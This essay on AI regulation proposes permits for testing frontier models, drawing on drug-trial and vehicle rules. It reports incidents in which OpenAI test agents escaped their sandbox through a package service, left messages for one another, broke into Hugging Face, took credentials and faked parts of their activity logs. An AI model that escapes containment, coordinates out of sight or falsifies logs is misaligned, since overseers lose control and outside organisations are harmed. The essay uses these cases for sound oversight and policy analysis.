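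Making the developer answerable leaves a gap when several developers use one contractor. Each would check its own test but have no right to see the others'. If four developers hold separate permits for the same faulty environment, only the permit office could notice. The office should therefore register the environment itself and, when one test goes wrong, suspend every permit that depends on that environment. A government tester such as AISI needs its own permit, because a developer can't answer for an agency it doesn't control.

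### What the conditions would leave uncovered

A developer could meet all five conditions and the model could still find a flaw nobody knows about. Physically disconnecting the machines removes most of that risk, though staff still have to carry software in and results out. If the test needs a live connection, some risk remains, and the office has to weigh it against the value of the test's results.

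The larger gap is training, which a permit scheme limited to tests would not cover. OpenAI's models learned to leave messages for one another before the July tests began, and Willison's log also describes OpenAI models that used public wikis to communicate while training on research tasks. The containment conditions should apply whenever a highly capable model can run programs or use a network, whether the developer calls the run a test or training.

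## Reporting what goes wrong and stopping the test

Containment sometimes fails, so a permit also has to state which events the developer must report, how soon and to whom, and who can stop the test. Regulators of drug trials and automated vehicles have rules on all of this. California wrote some for frontier models in 2025, but they did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

### What triggers a report

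In a drug trial, the sponsor must urgently report to the FDA any participant's reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. If a cancer patient dies and the cancer explains the death, the sponsor doesn't have to report it urgently. The rule also covers animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk, so a sponsor may have to report a risk before the drug has hurt anyone.

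Sponsors send far more reports than this rule requires. In 2016, Jarow and colleagues at the FDA published an audit of 160 urgent reports sent to the agency's cancer drug office. They judged only 22, or 14%, to be informative. A sample of that size puts the true share between about 9% and 20%. The office had been receiving more than 17,000 such reports a year, or nearly 50 a day, and had to pick out the useful ones.

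Sponsors probably over-report because a needless report does them almost no harm, while a missing one could get them into serious trouble. Cancer trials may be an extreme case, because patients often fall seriously ill anyway and it is hard to tell whether the drug was the cause. But any reporting trigger that depends on a company's judgement about causes will push a cautious company to report everything.

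NHTSA chose a more factual trigger for reporting vehicle crashes. Under a 2021 order, a company must report certain crashes if the automated driving system was on in the 30 seconds beforehand. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash, so it can't leave out a crash by blaming another driver. The drawback is that the agency also receives reports of crashes in which someone else hit a stationary robotaxi. In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor crashes, such as those with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage.

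### Why California's law missed the OpenAI incident

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
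- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

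On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but the third category also requires death or injury. Nobody died or was injured, and the law doesn't count a break-in at another company as that kind of harm. The first category requires an injury too, and nothing suggests that the damage came near the $1 billion required by the second.

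The fourth category is less clear-cut. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law's exclusion applies only to this category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a harder question, and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about it.

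Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings, so the state may not have known about the faked logs. Legislators' staff seem to have overlooked the fourth category. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly committees' background paper for the hearing, lists only death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damage as triggers.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack. In July 2025, the bill counted loss of control as an incident if it caused "damage to rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which costs money. Legislators later limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", one of several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents,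 according to the committee's September analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

The same change affected the reporting of stolen weights. The July draft required developers to report any theft. Under the final law, a developer whose frontier model is stolen doesn't have to tell the state until someone gets hurt, and by then the state has lost most of its chance to warn anyone.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a weak reason to leave out a case in which the developer's own model was the attacker, although the limit is sensible for a stolen laptop or a leaked password.

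### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The legislative session was almost over, and it was unclear whether the changes could be made in time.

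The word "could" is the best part of this proposal because it would cover dangerous conduct before anyone suffers a loss. But the rest of the wording is narrow. It could miss a model that escapes its test environment and moves through the developer's own network, because no third party is involved, or one that deletes another company's files without learning anything confidential. Monitoring is also different from reporting, so an amendment would have to say what the developer must do with the results.

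Another objection is that the extra staff and technology could protect established companies from smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, made this point in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, though he said such protections might also be necessary. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

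The objection has some merit, but a test permit can limit the problem. Only developers that test highly capable models with reduced safeguards would have to monitor those tests live. A small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's if it escapes, so low income is a poor reason to exempt the company, though it might justify a government offer of a shared test environment.

### Harm or broken containment

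A law can require a report when a test causes harm or as soon as containment fails. The table shows when each of four possible triggers would first have applied in the 2026 incidents, whether or not the company had noticed anything.

| Trigger | OpenAI | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, as in most of SB 53 | Never | Never |
| Loss of control that damages money or property, as in the July 2025 draft | Probably 11 July | Probably April |
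| Conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its information, as OpenAI proposed | 11 July at the latest | April |
| Any unpermitted connection out of the test or training environment | 26 May | April |

In OpenAI's case, the containment trigger applies more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also depends less on luck, because the harm a model does once it is on the internet depends on which computers it happens to find. A permit office learns as much from an escape that hurts nobody as from one that does harm.

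The main argument against a containment trigger is that it could produce a flood of reports like the one at the FDA's cancer office. Suppose a developer does 500,000 runs a year, and in one run in 1,000 the system tries to contact a forbidden address. If every attempt needed a report, the developer would send 500 a year. But if the network blocked 475 of those attempts and ten faulty set-ups explained the other 25, the developer could send ten urgent reports, one for each fault, and list the blocked attempts in a monthly table.

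Blocked attempts are still useful warnings. OpenAI found that one of its agents tried and failed to get internet access through the package service on 8 May, and that others succeeded by a similar method 18 days later. A monthly table would have arrived too late to prevent the successful attempts, but well before the attack in July.

A permit also makes this trigger much easier to apply than in a general law, because the program that ends a run at an unlisted connection can also record the event for the report. The developer should also report at once if a model alters its logs or obtains credentials that the test didn't give it. These triggers are factual, like the 30 seconds in NHTSA's order, and I don't expect them to produce many useless reports if the developer groups the events by cause.

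An outside trial also needs a rule that harm triggers a report, even when every connection the model made was allowed. For example, if a bank lets a model work on its network and the model wrongly closes 40 accounts, the permit office needs to know.

### When the deadline starts

Drug sponsors usually have 15 calendar days to send an urgent report, counted from when they decide that the event qualifies. If a suspected reaction is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, they have seven days, counted from when they first receive the information. The second starting point is stricter because sponsors can't postpone the deadline by taking longer to decide whether the event qualifies.

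NHTSA's 2021 order required companies to report serious crashes within one day of learning of them. The 2025 changes extended this to five days. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

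All the deadlines except the drug rule's 15 days start when the company learns of the event, so they don't count the time before that. The main dates in OpenAI's case illustrate this gap. They come from the company's reports, except for the 16 July disclosure, which is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; around this time, an internal team notices forbidden access |
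| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents first get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
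| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Anthropic took much longer to discover its incidents but then acted quickly. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

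If SB 53 had covered both cases, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report and Anthropic until 8 August. Both published well before those deadlines, but the attack on Hugging Face was already nine days old when OpenAI understood it, and Anthropic's earliest incident was at least 85 days old when Anthropic discovered it. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would have made very little difference, because nearly all the delay came before discovery.

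One remedy is to count the reporting deadline from when any employee or contractor first sees the event, even if that person doesn't understand it. If OpenAI had had to count from the alert on 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after the first break-in. A 24-hour deadline would have expired on 28 June, 13 days before the break-in. A short deadline is therefore worth having, but only if it is counted from when someone first sees the event.

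Staff may become afraid to write down a suspicion. The permit could reduce that risk by treating the first notice as a warning rather than an admission of fault, and by letting the developer withdraw it later with an explanation.

An earlier start would not have helped with Anthropic's April incident because nobody had noticed it. Permit holders should therefore have a duty to look for incidents. If the permit required an automated scan of every run's logs within a week, with a person reading whatever it flagged, the 30 April incident should have come to light by about 7 May instead of 24 July. Scans can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first scan did, but one that caught this incident in May would have given the victims a chance to change their passwords.

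### What a report must contain

A company can report an incident on time and still leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but did not mention the dragging.

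Cruise also met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said it had not seen the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the video. Cruise employees at the meeting knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

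The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000, after admitting that it had submitted a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a company that had raised billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, because it had to take its driverless cars off the road. Under SB 53 the maximum civil penalty is $1 million, so the threat of losing a permit would probably give an AI developer a stronger reason to report honestly.

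The Cruise case also suggests asking for evidence as well as a summary. An AI developer could send a short notice within 24 hours, saying what the model reached and whether the test had stopped, and then send the complete logs within 15 days. The office should be able to copy the logs itself, because a company may choose what to show and the agents in OpenAI's tests had altered some of their logs.

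OpenAI let outsiders investigate but limited what they could cover. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Their findings about the models are valuable, but no independent investigator has published an explanation of why the alert on 27 June did not stop the test. A permit could give the office access to staff and records without the company's consent.

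### Who should receive it

Under SB 53, reports go to the emergency office and are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary without names. It may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents, but a victim may not know enough to do so. Hugging Face, for example, detected its own intrusion and told law enforcement, but couldn't identify whose model had attacked it.

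Anthropic began its review in July because of OpenAI's public disclosure two days earlier. A confidential report would have been a poor substitute. If OpenAI had told only the emergency office, and the office had waited for its yearly summary, Anthropic would have heard nothing for more than five months, and the summary would have been anonymous.

Drug law handles this better by having the sponsor send each urgent report to every doctor running a trial of the drug as well as to the FDA. An AI permit office could likewise send a short warning to everyone who holds a similar permit. The warning should leave out details of software flaws until the supplier has fixed them, since a full description would help attackers. But the people whose systems the model reached need the details at once. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, while Anthropic took three days to notify its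 victims. I see no good reason for a permit to allow more than one day.

Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. According to Mission Local, agents hijacked a German website in May, and OpenAI had not made the incident public when Reuters connected the company to it in September.

Employees and contractors can fill some of these gaps if the law protects them. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before passing the bill. Contractors build and run some of the riskiest tests, and faults at one contractor, Irregular, affected four developers. A permit should therefore let a contractor's staff report directly to the office.

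### Who can stop the test

Drug sponsors must stop a trial within five working days of concluding that it poses an unreasonable and significant risk. The device rules usefully add an outer limit of 15 working days from when the sponsor first heard about the harmful effect, so a sponsor can't avoid stopping by not reaching a conclusion. The FDA can also impose a clinical hold.

These periods are too long for software. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

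NHTSA's 2020 order to EasyMile is a closer model for how quickly a regulator should stop a test. EasyMile, a French company, ran small driverless shuttles in the United States under an exemption for research and demonstrations. On 20 February, a shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly at about seven miles an hour and a passenger fell from her seat. Within a week, NHTSA suspended passenger service on all 16 of the company's shuttles, in ten states. It let service resume in May under a new safety plan that included seat belts.

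The harm was minor by the standards of SB 53, and NHTSA acted before anyone had fully explained the braking. It could do so because the shuttles needed its permission to be on the road. The order covered every shuttle of the same design, which made sense because they shared the same software. Towns whose shuttles had had no problems also lost service, but three months without a slow shuttle is a small hardship, and pausing an AI test affects even fewer outsiders.

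SB 53 gives the emergency office no similar power to halt a test. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could do this, but the final law doesn't include that requirement.

OpenAI's record suggests that a company with the power to stop its own test also needs a rule for when it must. On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other machines, but still advised that the test could continue. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents took more credentials and gained control of another machine. Staff were investigating during that time, which is reasonable if a stop requires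 proof, but an automatic stop would not have depended on their investigation.

OpenAI is building tools that can halt a type of test across the company and end a run if nobody answers an alert. It also plans to specify what behaviour must be escalated by staff and who decides whether to pause a test. These changes are sensible, but the company would still decide when to restart, and it restarted too soon in July.

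In a permitted test, the automatic stop, the named person, the contractor and the permit office should each be able to stop the runs without anyone else's agreement. After a break in containment, only the office should be able to approve a restart, and the developer should have to wait for its answer, as with a clinical hold. On 7 July, an official would have had good reason to ask whether anyone had seen this behaviour before, and the team that noticed it in May could have told them.

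## Keeping a test from becoming a release

A test can turn into a release without anyone deciding to release the product. This happens through scope creep, when a permitted test grows to include uses, users or periods that the permission did not cover. Income makes the problem worse, because a developer that earns money from a test has a reason to widen it and not to finish it. Older fields have had trouble with new uses, more users, longer periods and income from tests.

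### The test shuttle in Babcock Ranch

In March 2018, NHTSA let the transport company Transdev import a driverless shuttle, the EZ10, for a specific demonstration project. That autumn, Transdev used it to take children to school in Babcock Ranch, Florida. NHTSA said the company had neither disclosed this use nor received approval for it, and told Transdev to stop or risk being fined, losing its import permission or having the shuttle removed from the country. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating* reported that by then the shuttle had run for five weeks, carrying up to five pupils at a time on Fridays.

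Transdev defended the shuttle by saying that it went at 8 miles per hour on private roads with a human safety monitor, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Mini Self-Driving School Bus Stopped by NHTSA* (2018). These precautions lowered the risk, but a slow shuttle can still hurt someone, as happened when a passenger fell in a shuttle from the same maker in Columbus in 2020. Federal standards for school buses are also especially strict because children are vulnerable.

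Transdev used the vehicle that NHTSA had admitted, so the change would not have breached a permit that described only the vehicle. The same could happen in the June trial, in which a dozen banks use the software-writing model. Suppose the permit covers finding faults in existing programs, and one bank also lets the model write the program that decides who gets a loan. The model and the bank are the same, but loan applicants now face a risk that nobody has assessed. A permit should therefore name the task and the people it affects.

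### Convalescent plasma for 105,717 patients

Expanded access lets American patients receive an unapproved medicine outside a trial, as long as this does not interfere with the medicine's development. In April 2020, an expanded access programme began giving hospital patients convalescent plasma, a blood product from people who had recovered from COVID-19. Any American doctor could take part, according to *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States*. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717.

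*Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains that the programme existed mainly to provide access to plasma and only secondarily to test whether it worked. The programme produced useful safety data, which showed that fewer than 1% of patients had a reaction to the transfusion. But it had no control group, so researchers had to compare patients who received plasma with different antibody levels. Among 3,082 patients, about 22% of those given high-antibody plasma died within 30 days, against about 30% of those given low-antibody plasma.

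This could mean that good plasma saved lives, that poor plasma did harm, or that the two groups differed in some other way. Finding out which would have required a comparison group that received no plasma. Britain's RECOVERY trial had one. It randomly assigned about 11,600 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. RECOVERY could therefore test whether plasma saved lives, which the American programme could not do despite having about nine times as many patients.

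Some of the American hospitals could have run a similar trial. Gustafson and colleagues found that 378 of the programme's 2,239 sites had started a randomised trial of a COVID-19 medicine before plasma received emergency authorisation in August 2020, but only 78 had started a randomised trial of plasma. Expanded access was easier to run than a trial, and doctors did not have to tell patients that they might not get the treatment.

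The programme's organisers replied, reasonably, that most of the hospitals would never have joined a trial. Nearly half had started no trials in the two years before the pandemic, so expanded access probably gave their patients a treatment they could not otherwise have had. But this doesn't explain why hospitals with experienced research teams enrolled patients without a comparison group.

An AI trial can lose its comparison group in the same way. If 24 banks want the model and the permit allows 12, the developer can choose the 12 by lot and compare how many faults each group finds in six weeks. If it gives the model to all 24, it will learn how many faults the banks found, but not how many they would have found without it. The permit should set the number of users and bar the comparison group from using the model until the trial ends.

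### Renewals

Extending a test is often legal. In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, which let companies offer services that the state's rules on legal practice would otherwise forbid. The court planned a two-year pilot, but less than a year later it extended the pilot to seven years.

More time can produce better evidence, especially about rare harms. But by the seventh year, companies have staff and customers who depend on the scheme, and a regulator would have to take a service away from the public to close it. The EU limits real-world AI tests to a much shorter period of one year, though a company needs only to give notice with reasons to continue past six months.

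American drug law has stricter renewal rules for companies that charge patients for an unapproved drug. Permission to charge under expanded access for treatment lasts at most a year. According to the law firm AGG's summary of FDA draft guidance from 2022, a request to continue must meet the same requirements as the first and should point out anything new. The company cannot continue charging without the FDA's written agreement. An AI permit office should treat every extension this way, since a developer that needs more time after six weeks ought to be able to say what it has learned and what it is missing.

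### Income before the answer

A product can stay on sale for years while its maker still owes proof that it works. In 2011 the FDA provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company complete another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023.

This doesn't prove that the company delayed the trial for money. Many American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad. Makena also had an approval, which a product under a test permit would lack, but the incentive is the same. If the dozen banks together paid a developer $1 million a month during a trial, the developer would earn another $1 million for each month the final report was delayed, and a bad result would end the payments.

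### The rules on promotion, charging and prolonging

The FDA's rules on investigational products, which are still being tested, address this incentive in three ways. First, they restrict what the company may tell people. A drug company may not promote an investigational drug as safe or effective for the use under study, though it may publish scientific findings. Under the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs*, it also may not "commercially distribute or test market" the drug. FDA's *Preparing Notices of Availability of Investigational Medical Devices* (1999) describes a similar ban for devices.

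Second, the rules limit what companies may charge. A drug company that has permission to charge may recover only its direct costs, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines as costs that come solely from providing the drug. To charge for expanded access for treatment, it must also show "adequate progress" towards approval and list its milestones for the next year, according to LegalFix. A device company, by contrast, may charge enough to recover the costs of research and development as well as manufacture and handling.

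The drug version would suit AI better because it would let a developer charge the banks only for the computing their copies use and the staff who support them. The device version would also let the developer include the cost of training the model, which can be so large that the limit would hardly restrict the price.

Third, neither kind of company may "unduly prolong" a study. For drugs, this applies once the results appear good enough to support an application for approval. The device rule, in FindLaw's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*, also covers failure. If the data show that the FDA could not justify approving a high-risk device, or that a medium-risk device will not meet its performance standard, the company must end the study promptly. An AI permit needs to cover both success and failure, because a developer may want to keep using a model that has clearly failed its test,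 or keep using one that has passed without submitting it for release.

There is little evidence on enforcement. Eye on FDA, a commentator's blog, reviewed the FDA's past citations and found that action over the promotion of investigational drugs "has not been all that common". Companies may be obeying the rule, or the FDA may seldom check. The ban on prolonging is probably harder to enforce, since a company can nearly always name one more thing it wants to know. The charging rule is easier to enforce because the company has to ask first and its permission expires. A drafter should rely on fixed dates and numbers wherever possible and use words like "unduly" only for cases they don't cover.

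### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the access programme, called this a "gated research preview". According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and were to share what they learned with the wider industry. Anthropic said in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that the terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work.

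No law or permit required these limits, so Anthropic broke no conditions by changing them later. The programme is still a good case for deciding where a trial ends, because it grew in most of the ways described above. The table compares the programme at its start with the terms that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives for a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2.

| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.2, December 2026 |
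|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and life sciences research |
| Users | About 50 organisations | Organisations that apply and pass vetting |
| End date | None announced | None announced |
| Price per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and output | $25 and $125 | $8 and $40 |

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

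The April programme resembled a trial in that Anthropic chose the users, limited their work and promised to publish lessons. But the partners were using the model to find real flaws in their own software, and the programme had no announced end or single question whose answer would complete it. In drug terms, it was closer to expanded access than to a clinical trial. A permit office should have classed it as a restricted release and applied the release rules, with conditions suited to vetted users.

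The price alone doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so some partners may have paid little or nothing. And outsiders can't tell how the listed price compared with the direct cost of running the model.

Anthropic's announcements would raise a problem under the drug rules on promotion. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares them to OpenAI's launch of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also withheld a model and stressed its dangers. Such warnings can work as advertising because they suggest that the model is powerful. But the system card also described the model's misbehaviour in detail, and keeping such findings from the public would do more harm than the publicity. The drug rules distinguish promotion from scientific exchange, so they would let Anthropic publish the card but not claim that the model was safe when selling access.

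### The case for letting defenders in early

The main argument for wider access is that attackers will get similar models soon. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The project's partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a power company has to wait a year for a perfect trial, an attacker may find its flaws first.

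The reply is that each new organisation is another place where someone could misuse the model or the model could cause damage on its own. Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. To make similar abilities more widely available, it later developed its Claude Fable models, which add safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

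Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. If users find 1,000 flaws a week in shared software and the volunteers who maintain it can fix 300, the list of unfixed flaws grows by 700 a week and becomes worth stealing. A power company that scans its own programs can fix them itself, so it has a stronger case for access than someone scanning software that others maintain.

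The count of 10,000 flaws has the same weakness as the plasma data, because nobody knows how many the partners would have found with a model already on the market. There is still a strong case for giving early access to organisations that run critical systems and can repair what they find. That case supports granting the access openly, with its own safety conditions, because calling it a test would let a developer skip the release rules whenever the product was useful.

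### When the model under test joins the staff

A test can grow into internal use of the model, with no outside customer. The developer then gains faster research instead of fees, so a limit on charging has no effect. It is still unsettled whether EU law covers such use, but a permit can settle the question for the model under test.

Anthropic held back the first usable version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving staff wide access on 24 February. About a dozen groups of checks ran in that time, including one that replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. The reviewers found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. But staff later saw a few dozen significant incidents, and Anthropic concluded that only monitored internal use had revealed the most concerning behaviour. The review had included too few long tasks, and its short deadline had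 led reviewers to concentrate on obvious failures.

Internal use exposes a model to longer and more varied work than most tests do, so a developer could fairly argue that it is the best test. But engineers who need the model to finish their own work will be slower to switch it off. A developer that wants to learn from real work can ask for a permit that covers 20 named engineers for two weeks, with limited access and someone outside the team reading the logs.

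Anthropic has since adopted a longer wait for one kind of internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. He called this an experiment, and Constantin reports that the period may grow longer. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

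Critics have mostly asked how much the wait would slow AI progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models would lead to an AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the disaster by only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was more favourable. His group's forecasting model suggests that a 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland stresses that the second estimate is very uncertain, and the first comes from the same model.

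The amount of testing that fits into the wait is a more useful measure for a permit office. The hypothetical test of 10,000 runs would take about 33 days, which is too long for a 14-day wait but well within a 60-day one. The announced wait also ends on a set date, even if the tests haven't finished. A better rule would set a minimum wait and also require that someone outside the research team has read the results.

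If the 14-day wait starts only when training ends, a developer could use early versions for research before it begins. Mythos Preview, for example, went into internal use as an early version, before the final model existed. A permit should therefore cover each version that staff can use. The wait also doesn't apply to other internal work, such as writing code for products, which can affect customers just as quickly.

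### Closing the test

Every permit should have an expiry date on which the developer's access controls end the runs automatically. In an outside trial, the users also need a way to carry on without the model. A bank in a six-week trial, for example, should keep its old procedure working throughout, or it will ask for an extension because it can no longer do the job itself. The office could allow one extension, requiring the same evidence as for a new application.

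A new use should require a new application. Developers and officials will disagree about what counts as new, so the permit should include a test. One workable test is whether the change would alter the original answer about who could be harmed. Moving from old programs to loan decisions would clearly alter it, but correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions would not.

The developer should also publish the result within a fixed time, even if the test fails. American law requires this for many drug trials, usually within a year of completion, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline. An AI office could get better compliance by refusing new permits to a developer whose results are overdue. The published report should include the question, the number of runs, the answer and any incidents, but not details of unfixed software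 flaws.

Within 30 days of the permit's expiry, the developer should choose to release the model, repair it or withdraw it. Release means applying under the ordinary rules. Repair means naming the fault and applying for a new permit to test the corrected version. If the developer makes no choice in time, the office should treat the model as withdrawn, so that the developer cannot gain extra use of it by delaying.

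Withdrawal has to end internal use too, or the developer could keep a failed model as a research tool indefinitely. It also has to cover the stored weights, because an abandoned product can still turn up elsewhere years later, as the LLRICE601 rice did. The developer should delete the weights or protect them from theft as strictly as it did during the test.

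## Who should issue permits, and the case against them

Whoever issues test permits can refuse a test, halt it and decide when it restarts. A legislature could give that power to a new regulator, an existing testing body, licensed private evaluators or a review board inside the developer.

### Four possible issuers

A new regulator can have its powers and budget set by law from the start, which partly protects it from both the government in power and the companies. But it would begin with no staff or methods. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI plan with the same title, that many of the evaluation methods and certified assessors that federal rules would rely on do not exist yet and will take years to build. If a ban on non-compliant systems took effect while the permit office was still hiring, testing of those systems would stop.

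The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already has staff and access. By May 2026, it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). As a government body, it can use classified information more easily than a private firm.

CAISI's weakness is its lack of independence. No statute sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. The administration later renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.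 In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

A testing body should not approve its own tests either, because those tests can go wrong, as AISI's did. If CAISI issued permits, another department would have to decide whether to permit CAISI's own tests.

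Licensed private evaluators could pay market salaries and work quickly. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says they might also keep decisions away from White House politics. But developers would pay the firms that audit them, which could lead the firms to approve systems without real scrutiny. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic (2026) suggested in its *Advanced AI Framework* that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* finds no healthy market of such firms today. It proposes that government examiners do all the work at first and that accredited firms join only once enough capacity exists.

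Irregular's record supports that caution, and a firm that builds test environments should have no say in permits for tests that use them.

A developer's own board knows the model best, can read every log and might decide within an hour. But it works for the company that wants the test, and that company can change the board's rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions of this voluntary safety policy issued between February and July 2026. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a permit holder should not be able to rewrite the conditions of its permit.

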